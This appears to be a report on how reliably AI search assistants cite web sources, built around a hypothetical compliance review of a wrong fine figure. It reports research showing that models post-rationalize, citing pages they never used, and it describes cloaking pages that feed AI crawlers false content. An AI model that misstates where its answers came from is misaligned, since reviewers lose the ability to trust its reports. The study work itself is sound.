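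Google has separate rules for people who use search only through the interface of Gemini Enterprise, its ready-made workplace assistant. In December 2025, these rules prohibited customers from copying search-based answers, without exception. Under a change that Google Cloud dates to 22 April 2026, customers can store the answers for as long as legal compliance requires, and employees can save individual answers. The two-year allowance doesn't apply under these rules.

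The providers' terms conflict with some kinds of record-keeping. An employee who pastes the supplier answer into a report probably complies with both providers' terms, since Google expressly lets users save individual answers. The conflict arises when a company wants a program to do this for every conversation. Google also forbids customers to use its links to select pages for crawling or scraping. A tool that automatically downloads every cited page would preserve the evidence the reviewer needs, but would probably break the contract.

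Checking the stored answers in bulk could also be a problem. Google prohibits customers from analysing search-based answers or learning from them, and Microsoft prohibits them from using Bing's output to "train, evaluate or improve any AI Model". Both companies presumably want to stop rivals from copying their services, but read literally, the wording could also cover an auditor who checks a thousand saved answers to measure how often the assistant gets fines wrong.

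A person who clicks a link and saves the page by hand is in a better position, because Google says that separate terms govern what happens on the destination page. Those would usually be the website's own terms.

### Why reopening the link is weak evidence

Without the original text, the reviewer will open the two links in Copilot's answer, but these show only what the pages contain now. Since the conversation, the regulator may have corrected the notice, reduced the fine on appeal or moved the page to a new address, and the newspaper may have edited its article.

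Even if the page has not changed since, a reviewer cannot be sure that Copilot read the same text. Microsoft says Copilot Chat draws its web content only from Bing's index, the collection of pages that Bing has already visited and stored. Copilot may therefore have read an older version of the notice than the one on the regulator's website that day, or only an extract.

Running the search again has similar problems, even with the exact queries. Bing will search its current index and may rank the pages differently, especially if the reviewer is in another country. Asking Copilot the original question again adds more variation, because the model may write different queries. A page with the figure of €400,000 would be a good lead, but the reviewer learns very little from not finding one, since the original page may have dropped out of the results.

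Some websites also use cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to certain visitors, such as search engines or AI systems, and another version to everyone else. A server can tell visitors apart because each request arrives with a network address and usually the name of the visitor's software. For example, a competitor of the supplier could publish a page that shows a report of a large fine to Bing's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index, and a harmless product review to anyone with a browser. The reviewer would open the link, see the product review and conclude that Copilot had made up the fine.

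The reviewer can test for cloaking by requesting the page under the name of Bing's crawler and comparing the result with the normal page. A difference would be strong evidence of cloaking, but two identical copies don't rule it out. A careful owner will check the network address too, and the reviewer can't send requests from Bing's addresses. The owner may also have removed the special version in the past six months.

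Even without deception, a simple program may receive an almost empty page where an ordinary browser shows the full content, as in Zhang's test. In the supplier case, this could make Copilot look careless for missing a figure that its tools never received.

A copy in a public web archive can help if it was made close to the date of the conversation. It comes from an independent party, and it could show that the notice contained the figure €400,000 in the week of the question. It doesn't show what was in Bing's index, and a website can show the archive's crawler something different from what it shows other visitors.

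### The supplier case after six months

The company in this example keeps Copilot conversations for two years but never changed the default for audit entries. The reviewer's questions then have these answers:

| Question | Where the answer is | What the reviewer can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and when? | The message in the employee's mailbox | The app and other details in the expired audit entry |
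| What did the employee ask, and what did Copilot answer? | The same message | – |
| Did Copilot search the web? | `WebSearchQuery` in the stored response | – |
| What did it search for? | The query text beside that term | – |
| Which pages did the answer cite? | The links in the stored response | – |
| Which other pages did Bing return? | No known record | Titles and addresses of pages that Copilot read or passed over without linking to them |
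| What web text did Copilot receive? | No known record | The extracts, including any figure for the fine |
| What did the notice contain that day? | The regulator's files, or an archived copy | The version in Bing's index |
| Which model wrote the answer? | The audit entry, which has expired | The model's name and version |
| Did a page contain hidden instructions? | No reliable record | The page as Copilot received it, and any warning in the expired audit entry |

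The reviewer should be able to confirm from the mailbox, within an hour or so, that the employee reported Copilot's answer accurately and that Copilot searched for the right company. That may be enough to clear the employee. To explain the wrong figure, the reviewer has to ask the regulator when it published the notice and whether it ever changed the amount.

If the regulator replies that the notice said €400,000 until it was corrected the following week, Copilot most likely repeated the regulator's mistake. If the notice has always said €40,000, the reviewer can check the news article next. If the newspaper has an earlier version with the extra zero, that version is a plausible source of the error, though there is still no proof that Copilot read it. If the newspaper kept no earlier version, the reviewer can't tell whether the wrong figure came from the article, from a page that Copilot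 read but didn't cite, or from the model itself.

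## Audits of the citations in live AI search products

A link in the supplier answer can fail in four ways. The address may be dead or invented. The page may be real but not mention a fine. The page may be a copy of an article first published elsewhere. Or the page may be a poor source that the assistant reported accurately. Since 2023, researchers and journalists have checked large numbers of such links, and their results give a rough idea of how common each failure is.

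### Recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later audits have adapted. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The paper counted every sentence about the outside world as a statement, however obvious, and left out only sentences such as questions to the user.

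Suppose the supplier answer has ten sentences and nine links, and the reviewer checks them all:

| Sentences | Links | What the reviewer finds | Supported sentences | Accurate links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, one each | Each page fully supports its sentence | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | The notice confirms the fine and a news article confirms the appeal | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, one each | Neither page supports its sentence | 0 | 0 |
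| 2 | None | Nothing to check | 0 | – |
| **10** | **9** | | **6** | **7** |

Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is 7 out of 9, or 78%.

Links that each support only part of a sentence, like those in the sentence with two links, count as accurate if together they support all of it and no single link does so alone. If the assistant added a third link, to a page confirming both the fine and the appeal, the two partial links would no longer count as accurate. Precision would drop to 6 out of 10, even though the answer would be better sourced.

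Both measures are needed, because an answer with one correctly cited sentence and nine unsourced ones has a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%. Neither shows whether the answer is true. If the regulator's notice had an extra zero, a sentence that repeated the mistake and linked to the notice would still count as supported.

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, and paid 34 people to check the answers. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

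Bing Chat had the best precision (89.5%) but the lowest ratings for usefulness, probably because it copied its sources closely. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it reproduced accurate sentences about biological evolution. Its links supported those sentences, but they didn't answer the question. These products are now more than three years old, so the figures are mainly useful as a historical baseline.

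### Links that lead nowhere

A dead link can mean that the page has since disappeared or that the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to distinguish the two cases. If an address returned an error and the archive had no copy of the page, the researchers classed the address as invented.

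They tested about 23,300 addresses that ten models gave in answers to 100 research questions. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's deep research agent had a fairly high share of dead links (10.1%), but most of those pages had once existed, and only 3.5% of its addresses were invented. For four of OpenAI's other search-equipped models, every dead link appeared to be invented, though each sample had only 296 to 402 addresses.

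The researchers call their estimates lower bounds, partly because they left out sites that refuse automated visitors. But the estimates could be too high for obscure or very recent pages, because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented.

The same researchers collected another 168,021 addresses from three newer models, which answered expert-written questions in 32 fields. Of these addresses, 8.2% were dead, and the share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. These figures cover more than citations, because for Anthropic and OpenAI the researchers took the addresses from the response fields that list search results and consulted sources, which include pages that the answer never links to. Some of the dead links may therefore reflect an out-of-date search index and may never have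 reached a reader.

Dead links also seem fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave the three models a small program that tests whether an address works, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify 10–20% of addresses, mostly because websites blocked it. A much weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, sometimes for 14 rounds.

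Journalism researchers found much higher rates of broken or invented links when they asked for addresses directly. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Of the 200 answers from xAI's Grok 3, 154 had links to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers had invented or broken links. The request may have encouraged guessing, because a tool that couldn't find the article had to either supply an address or decline. Ordinary questions, such as an employee's question about a fine, don't demand an address.

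Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tested ten models in March and April 2026 and found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of each model's links led to pages that no longer existed or could not be reached. The rate was above 14% for both Google models. Some of these links were to good sources that had gone offline. For a question about climate projections, one model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that the government had shut down months earlier.

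### Real pages that do not support the claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the sources that models cite support their answers to medical questions. The team's program, SourceCheckup, writes the questions and scores the cited sources. Doctors independently checked its results. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), explains that the team automated the work because medical experts are expensive and new models appear quickly.

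*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarizes this study as finding that models without web access gave valid addresses only 40–70% of the time, while models with search invented none. But Seo and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that up to 90% of medical answers lacked full support from their sources. A health paper, *When fluency outpaces provenance*, adds that even when the model could search, valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers.

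*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test, which put 303 questions to nine search and deep research products in August 2025. More than half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and experts in various fields supplied the rest. GPT-5 then judged about 80,000 pairs of statements and pages.

Three of the eight measures in *DeepTRACE* assess whether the answer is one-sided, overconfident or padded with irrelevant sentences. Three concern the list of sources, including how many statements no listed page supports. The other two are citation accuracy, which is close to precision, and citation thoroughness, which is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer contains. Thoroughness is stricter than recall. If the regulator's notice and the news article both confirm the fine and the answer links only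 to the notice, the sentence counts fully towards recall, but its thoroughness is 50%.

| Product | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed page supports |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, deep research** | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| **YouChat, deep research** | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| **Copilot, Think Deeper** | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| **Perplexity, deep research** | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| **Gemini, deep research** | 50.3% | 53.6% |
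| **GPT-5, web search** | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The two GPT-5 rows are the most useful because they show how much the search mode can matter under one model name. The 40–80% range in the paper's summary covers the deep research products but not ordinary GPT-5 web search, which most employees would use for a quick question.

Some of the other numbers are doubtful. The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the table. Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile. A link can only be accurate if its page supports the sentence, so both figures can be right only if most of Perplexity's accurate links were attached to sentences that GPT-5 had classed as irrelevant. GPT-5 and human checkers also agreed only moderately on whether pages supported sentences (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 tasks), so small differences between products don't mean much.

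Seo and colleagues worked on a far larger scale. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and sent each one to ten models from five companies. They then downloaded the cited pages and had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini grade 761,495 citations on a five-level scale:

| Grade | Relation between answer and page | Counts as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
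| **Supported** | The page backs every claim | No |
| **Amplified** | The answer drops an important qualification | No |
| **Contradicted** | The answer turns a cautious claim into a definite one, or reverses it | No |
| **Misattributed** | The page has only loosely related evidence | Yes |
| **Fabricated** | The page supports none of the claims | Yes |

By this standard, 30.6% of citations failed, most of them in the "fabricated" group. A compliance reviewer would probably want a stricter standard, because if the notice announced a proposed fine and the answer reported an actual one, the citation would count as contradicted but still pass.

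Failure rates ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for the worst model, with GPT-5 at 42.3%. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, and Seo and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation to the company. They suspect that the search systems behind the models matter more than the models.

This comparison may not be valid for Claude. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity put citation markers in the text of an answer, so the researchers tested two sentences around each marker. Anthropic and Google return citations in structured fields, and the researchers report using the `cited_text` field. In Anthropic's search responses, that field contains a short excerpt from the cited page, and Claude's own sentence is elsewhere in the response. The paper describes the tested text as part of the answer, so the researchers may have handled this correctly. If they didn't, they compared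 each page with an excerpt from itself, and Claude's low failure rate would mean very little.

Comparing two models from the same company avoids this problem. Perplexity's reasoning model had a failure rate of 18.0%, against 34.1% for its standard model, and the reasoning model used half as many citations. That suggests a model can improve by using the same search system more carefully.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged the answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini accounted for many of the sourcing problems, with a rate of 72%, while the other three assistants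 were each below 25%.

The EBU (2025) press release defines sourcing problems as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, so an answer with no source falls into the same category as one that credits a broadcaster with something it never reported. A false attribution could send an investigation in the wrong direction, whereas a missing one is an inconvenience for a reviewer.

### Copies in place of the original

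A cited page can fully support a claim but be the wrong version of an article. News articles often appear on several sites, because publishers license them to portals such as Yahoo News and other sites copy them without permission. If a newspaper corrects a supplier's fine from €400,000 to €40,000, a copy elsewhere may keep the old figure. An answer that repeats the old figure and cites that copy would not lose citation precision, because the copy does support the sentence.

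The Tow Center found several cases in which AI search tools cited copies of news articles instead of the originals. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles for three of the ten excerpts from that paper, and Perplexity's free version cited an unofficial copy for another. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune* at the time. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, so the copy may have been the only version the tool could reach. Even when a publisher blocks AI companies, its reporting can therefore appear in an answer that links to another site.

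CJR gives no overall count of copies, so these cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Overall, CJR found that the eight tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the requests, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

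The test was fair in one respect, since the researchers picked excerpts whose originals appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. But few people use an assistant to identify a passage they already have, and the researchers ran each request only once. OpenAI replied that it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy, and Microsoft replied that it respects websites' instructions to crawlers. Neither company addressed the findings or disputed the method.

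### Poor sources, accurately cited

The assistant could also report a page correctly when the page is a bad basis for a decision. To measure this, Seo and colleagues sorted every cited page by subject and type of publisher, then scored each combination for suitability from 1 to 5 with the help of expert panels. A personal blog scores 1 on a medical question, while a developers' forum scores 5 on a programming question. They count citations that score 1 or 2 as unsuitable.

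Overall, 27.1% of citations were unsuitable. The share was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance and 21.1% in other subjects. Of all citations, 19.8% failed only on suitability. Their pages fit the question and the answers didn't seriously misreport them, so a check of whether pages support claims would have passed them all.

The models whose citations more often supported their claims tended to cite less suitable sources. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies, and 8.0% of its citations were unsuitable. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 31.8% from blogs and social media, and 30.1% were unsuitable. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it accurately, while the models from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, most of which did not support the answers' claims.

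The scores depend on the type of publisher, so they are a fairly crude guide to quality. A careful blog post by a specialist lawyer gets a worse score than an outdated government page. The method still gives a sensible result for the supplier question, because a regulator's notice is clearly better evidence than a blog.

Another kind of doubtful source is a page that a language model wrote. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. They could read 19,154 of these and ran the text through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed about 16% of those pages as AI-generated.

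Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is probably a little too low, because it matches a calculation that includes the pages the researchers couldn't read.

The detector, Pangram, made no mistakes on a test set of 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. If AI did write all of those articles, the true share of AI pages among the citations may be well above 16%. On the other hand, all the human texts in the test set were from before 2022, so the test couldn't show how Pangram treats a recent article whose human author used AI to polish the wording. A check of 200 flagged pages found no disclosures of AI use, so there is no independent way to confirm the results.

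AI-written text can be accurate, and some of the flagged pages were on respectable sites, including a US government archive of medical papers. The flagged pages were spread across 1,754 sites, two thirds of which had exactly one, so an operator couldn't remove many of them by blocking a few bad sites. Factually, a site with 28 flagged pages, describes itself as an AI-powered research tool, so an assistant that cites it is using another AI system's answer as evidence.

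This matters for the supplier case because a second source normally makes a reviewer more confident. If an AI-written company profile took the €400,000 figure from the same faulty news article, the answer could cite both pages, and two sources would appear to confirm the mistake. This can happen without anyone intending it, although some people do publish pages to influence AI answers.

### Why the headline percentages cannot be compared

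These audits counted different things, so the failure rates for AI citations in their summaries (3%, 30% and more than 60%) can all be correct.

| Audit | Products and date | Questions | Judge | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4 products, early 2023 | 1,450 on mixed topics | Paid annotators | 51.5% of sentences fully supported |
| CJR | 8 products, February 2025 | 200 news excerpts | Researchers | Over 60% of answers wrong |
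| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 9 products, August 2025 | 303, mostly debates | GPT-5 | 40–80% of deep research citations accurate |
| EBU and BBC | 4 products, published October 2025 | News questions | Journalists | 45% of answers with a significant problem |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* | 10 models from 2025 or earlier | 100 research tasks | Automatic link test | 3–13% of addresses invented |
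| Seo and colleagues | 10 models, spring 2026 | 11,200 from Stack Exchange | gpt-4o-mini | 30.6% of citations unsupported |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 4 products, published May 2026 | 712 on public issues | Pangram | About 16% of readable pages AI-generated |

The failure rate depends heavily on whether auditors count links, sentences or whole answers. In the ten-sentence supplier answer, 22% of the links are inaccurate, 40% of the sentences lack full support, and the answer as a whole contains an error. If every answer looked like this one, auditors could accurately report a failure rate of 22%, 40% or 100%, depending on the unit they chose. The unit also mattered in tests by Seo and colleagues, where 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed for lack of support, but 62.9% of its answers had at least one such citation because it used an average of 12.7 citations per answer. If the failures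 had been spread at random over answers of that length, about 83% of answers would have had at least one, so the failures probably cluster in certain answers.

The results also depend on the questions chosen. Liu and colleagues found a recall of 63.4% on Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% on essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. A question about a fine is closer to the Google searches. Seo and colleagues deliberately chose communities where companies have a commercial interest in the answers. The supplier question is somewhat similar, since suppliers publish a great deal about themselves.

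Audits also differ in strictness. Liu and colleagues counted a sentence as supported only if its sources supported all of it, whereas Seo and colleagues passed some sentences that reversed their source's meaning. In the EBU and BBC study, 45% of answers had a significant problem. The share rises to 81% when minor problems are included, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

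Automated judges make large audits practical, but they can only assess pages that a program can download. Seo and colleagues failed to retrieve the pages behind 36.8% of citations, and forums and blogs were the most likely to be missing, so they think the true share of unsuitable sources is higher than they reported. The downloaded text may also differ from what the model read. If the download was incomplete, as many were in Zhang's test, a correct citation could look fabricated.

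An AI search product can cite different sources depending on how the user reaches it. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface*, put 614 questions to the websites and mobile apps of four Chinese assistants, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Only about half of the cited sites overlapped between the website and the app of the same assistant. Nearly 40% of the listed sources never appeared in the body of the answer, so an audit that counts the source list will get different results from one that counts links in the text. The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject, since they work for a Beijing company that studies the visibility of brands in AI answers. Still, the difference between website and app suggests that an audit of the public ChatGPT website may not describe an assistant that an operator builds on OpenAI's API.

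Products change faster than audits appear. The models that Seo and colleagues tested in spring 2026 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's guide now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing the audits by date would mix all the differences above with any real improvement. Repeating a test under similar conditions is much more informative, and the BBC came closest to doing this. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's own study of February 2025 to 37% in the later one. The 37% must refer to a subset, presumably the BBC's answers, because the figure for all 22 broadcasters was 45%.

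## Experiments on whether models use the pages they cite

Most of these audits compared an answer with the page it cites, which can't show whether the model got the statement from that page. Suppose the model learned about the supplier's fine during training. It could write "€400,000" from memory and then link to the regulator's notice because the notice gives the same figure. The link would pass a check for support even though the model didn't use the notice to write the answer.

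Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a page that supports this. The citation is correct but unfaithful. If the model instead cited a page about Berlin's nightlife, the citation would be neither. They call answering first and finding a page afterwards post-rationalization.

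An employee who only wants to confirm the fine may not care whether the model used the page it cites, because a correct link is useful either way. It matters more to a reviewer who has to explain a wrong figure, because the error may not have come from the cited page.

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then look for pages to support it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence, and 18% of those that used outside sources described such systems. In the experiments below, the model has the pages in its context before it answers, so its citations could be faithful.

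### Where the figure of 57% comes from

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them. For each question, they gave it five short Wikipedia passages and recorded which passage it cited for each statement. They then copied a few words of a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The pasted words had no context, so they gave the model no good reason to cite that passage. If the model now cited it for the same statement, the researchers counted this as post-rationalization.

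| Where they pasted the words | How often the model cited that passage |
|---|---|
| An unrelated passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This figure measures how often Command R+ could be led to cite a passage by adding a few matching words to it. It doesn't measure how often the model answers from memory when nobody has tampered with the passages.

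The percentages also exclude tests in which the model didn't repeat the original statement in the second run. It repeated the statement in only 63–70% of second runs, and the 12% is 116 out of 936 such cases, from 1,344 tests. If the researchers calculated the 57% in the same way, the model cited the planted passage in roughly 36–40% of all tests of that kind. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one statement, so it may sometimes have kept the original citation and added the new one.

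Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that their evidence is limited. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that a model took a statement from the page it cites.

### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and on three search agents based on it, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had built these agents using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in this case mainly correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether this training also made the citations more faithful.

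Researchers copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence into a passage that the model had not cited. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

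Their main improvement was a control, a second run without the pasted words. This shows how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. In the main test the control rate was zero, as the researchers had expected, because the model gives the same answer whenever its input is the same. The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage:

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
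|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions (Wikipedia)** | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| **QAMPARI (Wikipedia)** | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| **HAGRID (Wikipedia)** | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| **RAGTruth (web pages)** | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

These rates are far below 57%. The control subtracted nothing here, so it doesn't explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models, chose the pasted words differently and counted different cases. The low rate on web pages also suggests that a figure from Wikipedia questions may not apply to an assistant that searches the open web.

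The control mattered more when the researchers pasted words into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. If they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the base model cited the altered passage in 79–90% of cases. This doesn't show that the pasted words attracted citations. The figure was 100% without them, since the researchers had chosen only passages that the model already cited.

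Reinforcement learning brought no detectable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch performed about as well as the base model. R-Search was slightly worse on all four question sets, though the difference was statistically significant only for RAGTruth. The study could have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points. The result makes sense because training never rewarded the agents for citing the right passage.

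However, the agents received five fixed passages instead of running their own searches, as they had learned to do, and Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to as many as 52% of the questions in one set. Khan and Bhuyan also offer another explanation for their results. The altered passage does contain the pasted words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check individual cases to see which explanation fits better.

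### Changing the fact

Pasting words into a passage tests the citation, but changing the fact itself is a more direct test of whether the model uses the pages. In the supplier case, someone could replace €400,000 with €700,000 in every page and ask the question again. If the model now answers €700,000, it took the figure from the pages. If it still answers €400,000, it must have learned the figure in training.

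In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether six open models used the pages they cited, mostly by changing dates in the pages. The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the Qwen models, it tended to rise with size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory still had a citation.

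The result depends on how believable the false value is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved a date by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. The largest Qwen model often detected the change, and in about a quarter of its records the answer included both values and an objection to the source. In an early version of the test, the researchers left the true value in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

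The researchers also tried to identify which answers came from memory, using a program that judges whether a passage supports a statement. It did no better than chance. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But in this test no passage agreed, because they had removed the true value from all of them. A careful human reader would have seen the mismatch, so this result mostly shows that the program was weak. The argument is stronger for ordinary pages. If the €400,000 figure really is in the notice, even a perfect comparison of the answer with the notice can't show where the model got it.

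### Which parts of a model decide to cite

Researchers who have a copy of a model can also examine its internal signals. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using activation patching, which means copying an internal signal from one run of a model into another run and seeing what changes.

They ran each question twice. In one example, the question asks for the capital of Uganda. The first run included the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the second included a similar sentence about something else. The model should cite the document only in the first run. To measure its inclination to cite, the researchers compared its scores for two possible next tokens after the answer: an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence. They then swapped one signal at a time and calculated:

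Share restored = (patched run − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

For example, suppose the bracket scores 4 points above the full stop with the relevant document and 2 points below it with the irrelevant one. If copying one signal from the first run into the second puts the bracket 1 point above the full stop, the share restored is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half.

Many parts of the model contributed to citations, and no single component controlled them. Disrupting one component in the middle of the model removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10–30%.

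One important signal was at the word "Uganda" in the question. Swapping that signal between the two runs could create or remove a citation, even though the question was identical in both. The signal seems to indicate that the same name also appears in the document. The signal at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important, but it should have mattered a great deal if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss therefore suspect that whether the model cites a document depends largely on matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

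In a further test, making the components that favour citations 20% stronger produced more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, and almost never affected whether the answer was correct. This fits the idea that citing and answering are partly separate processes.

But the researchers did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. The choice of documents may also exaggerate the role of names, because one of the main differences between the two runs was whether the document mentioned Uganda. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder test. The experiment also used only one small model, with one document and simple questions. If larger models work the same way, an assistant could cite a page because it names the supplier, even if the amount of the fine came from elsewhere.

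### Removing pages one at a time

To find out whether a particular page affected an answer, researchers can remove it and see how much less likely the answer becomes. For a page d:

Influence of d = log p(answer given all pages) − log p(answer given all pages except d)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the same kind of difference to compare methods of scoring sources. It removes the sources each method ranks highest, and the method whose removed sources cause the larger drop is better.

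Suppose only the notice mentions the fine, and the model gives "€400,000" a probability of 90% with all the pages and 10% without the notice. Using natural logarithms, the influence of the notice is log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. A page has an influence of 0 if removing it doesn't change the probability.

Now suppose a news article reports the same fine. Removing either the notice or the article leaves the probability at 90%, because the model can still read the figure in the other. Each page therefore scores 0, although removing both would lower the probability to 10%.

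Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this problem. They imagine adding the pages one at a time, in every possible order, and give each page the average of what it adds:

| Order | Added by the notice | Added by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Notice first | 2.2 | 0 |
| Article first | 0 | 2.2 |
| **Average** | **1.1** | **1.1** |

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists the properties that make this method attractive: the shares add up to the total effect, two pages that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a page that never changes anything gets nothing. But the equal split is a rule for sharing credit, so the model may still have taken the figure only from the article.

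Under either method, a low score can mean that a page was irrelevant or that the model had already learned the same information in training. If the model had already learned about the fine, for example, the probability might be 90% with or without the pages, and both pages would score 0.

For *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then gave the models a mix of passages from those documents and passages from documents outside the training set. With three of the four scoring methods, scores tended to be lower after the training. Using the scores to tell the two kinds of passage apart was correct at most 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Abbas and colleagues likewise found that removing single passages was a poor way to tell which answers came from memory.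 Comparing the model's probability for the disputed word with and without the passages worked better, but they still consider it too inaccurate to act on.

Pages that a model doesn't cite can also influence its output. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two expected articles. The researchers then removed documents one at a time. Removing one of the cited articles had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is a single example, and a change in the citations doesn't mean that the answer itself depended on the document.

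### The cost, and what to do with closed models

For an answer based on 20 pages, the removal test takes 21 runs, one with all the pages and 20 that each leave out a different page. Calculating exact Shapley values requires a run for every possible combination of pages, which is 2^20, or 1,048,576 runs. In practice, researchers run only a sample of the combinations.

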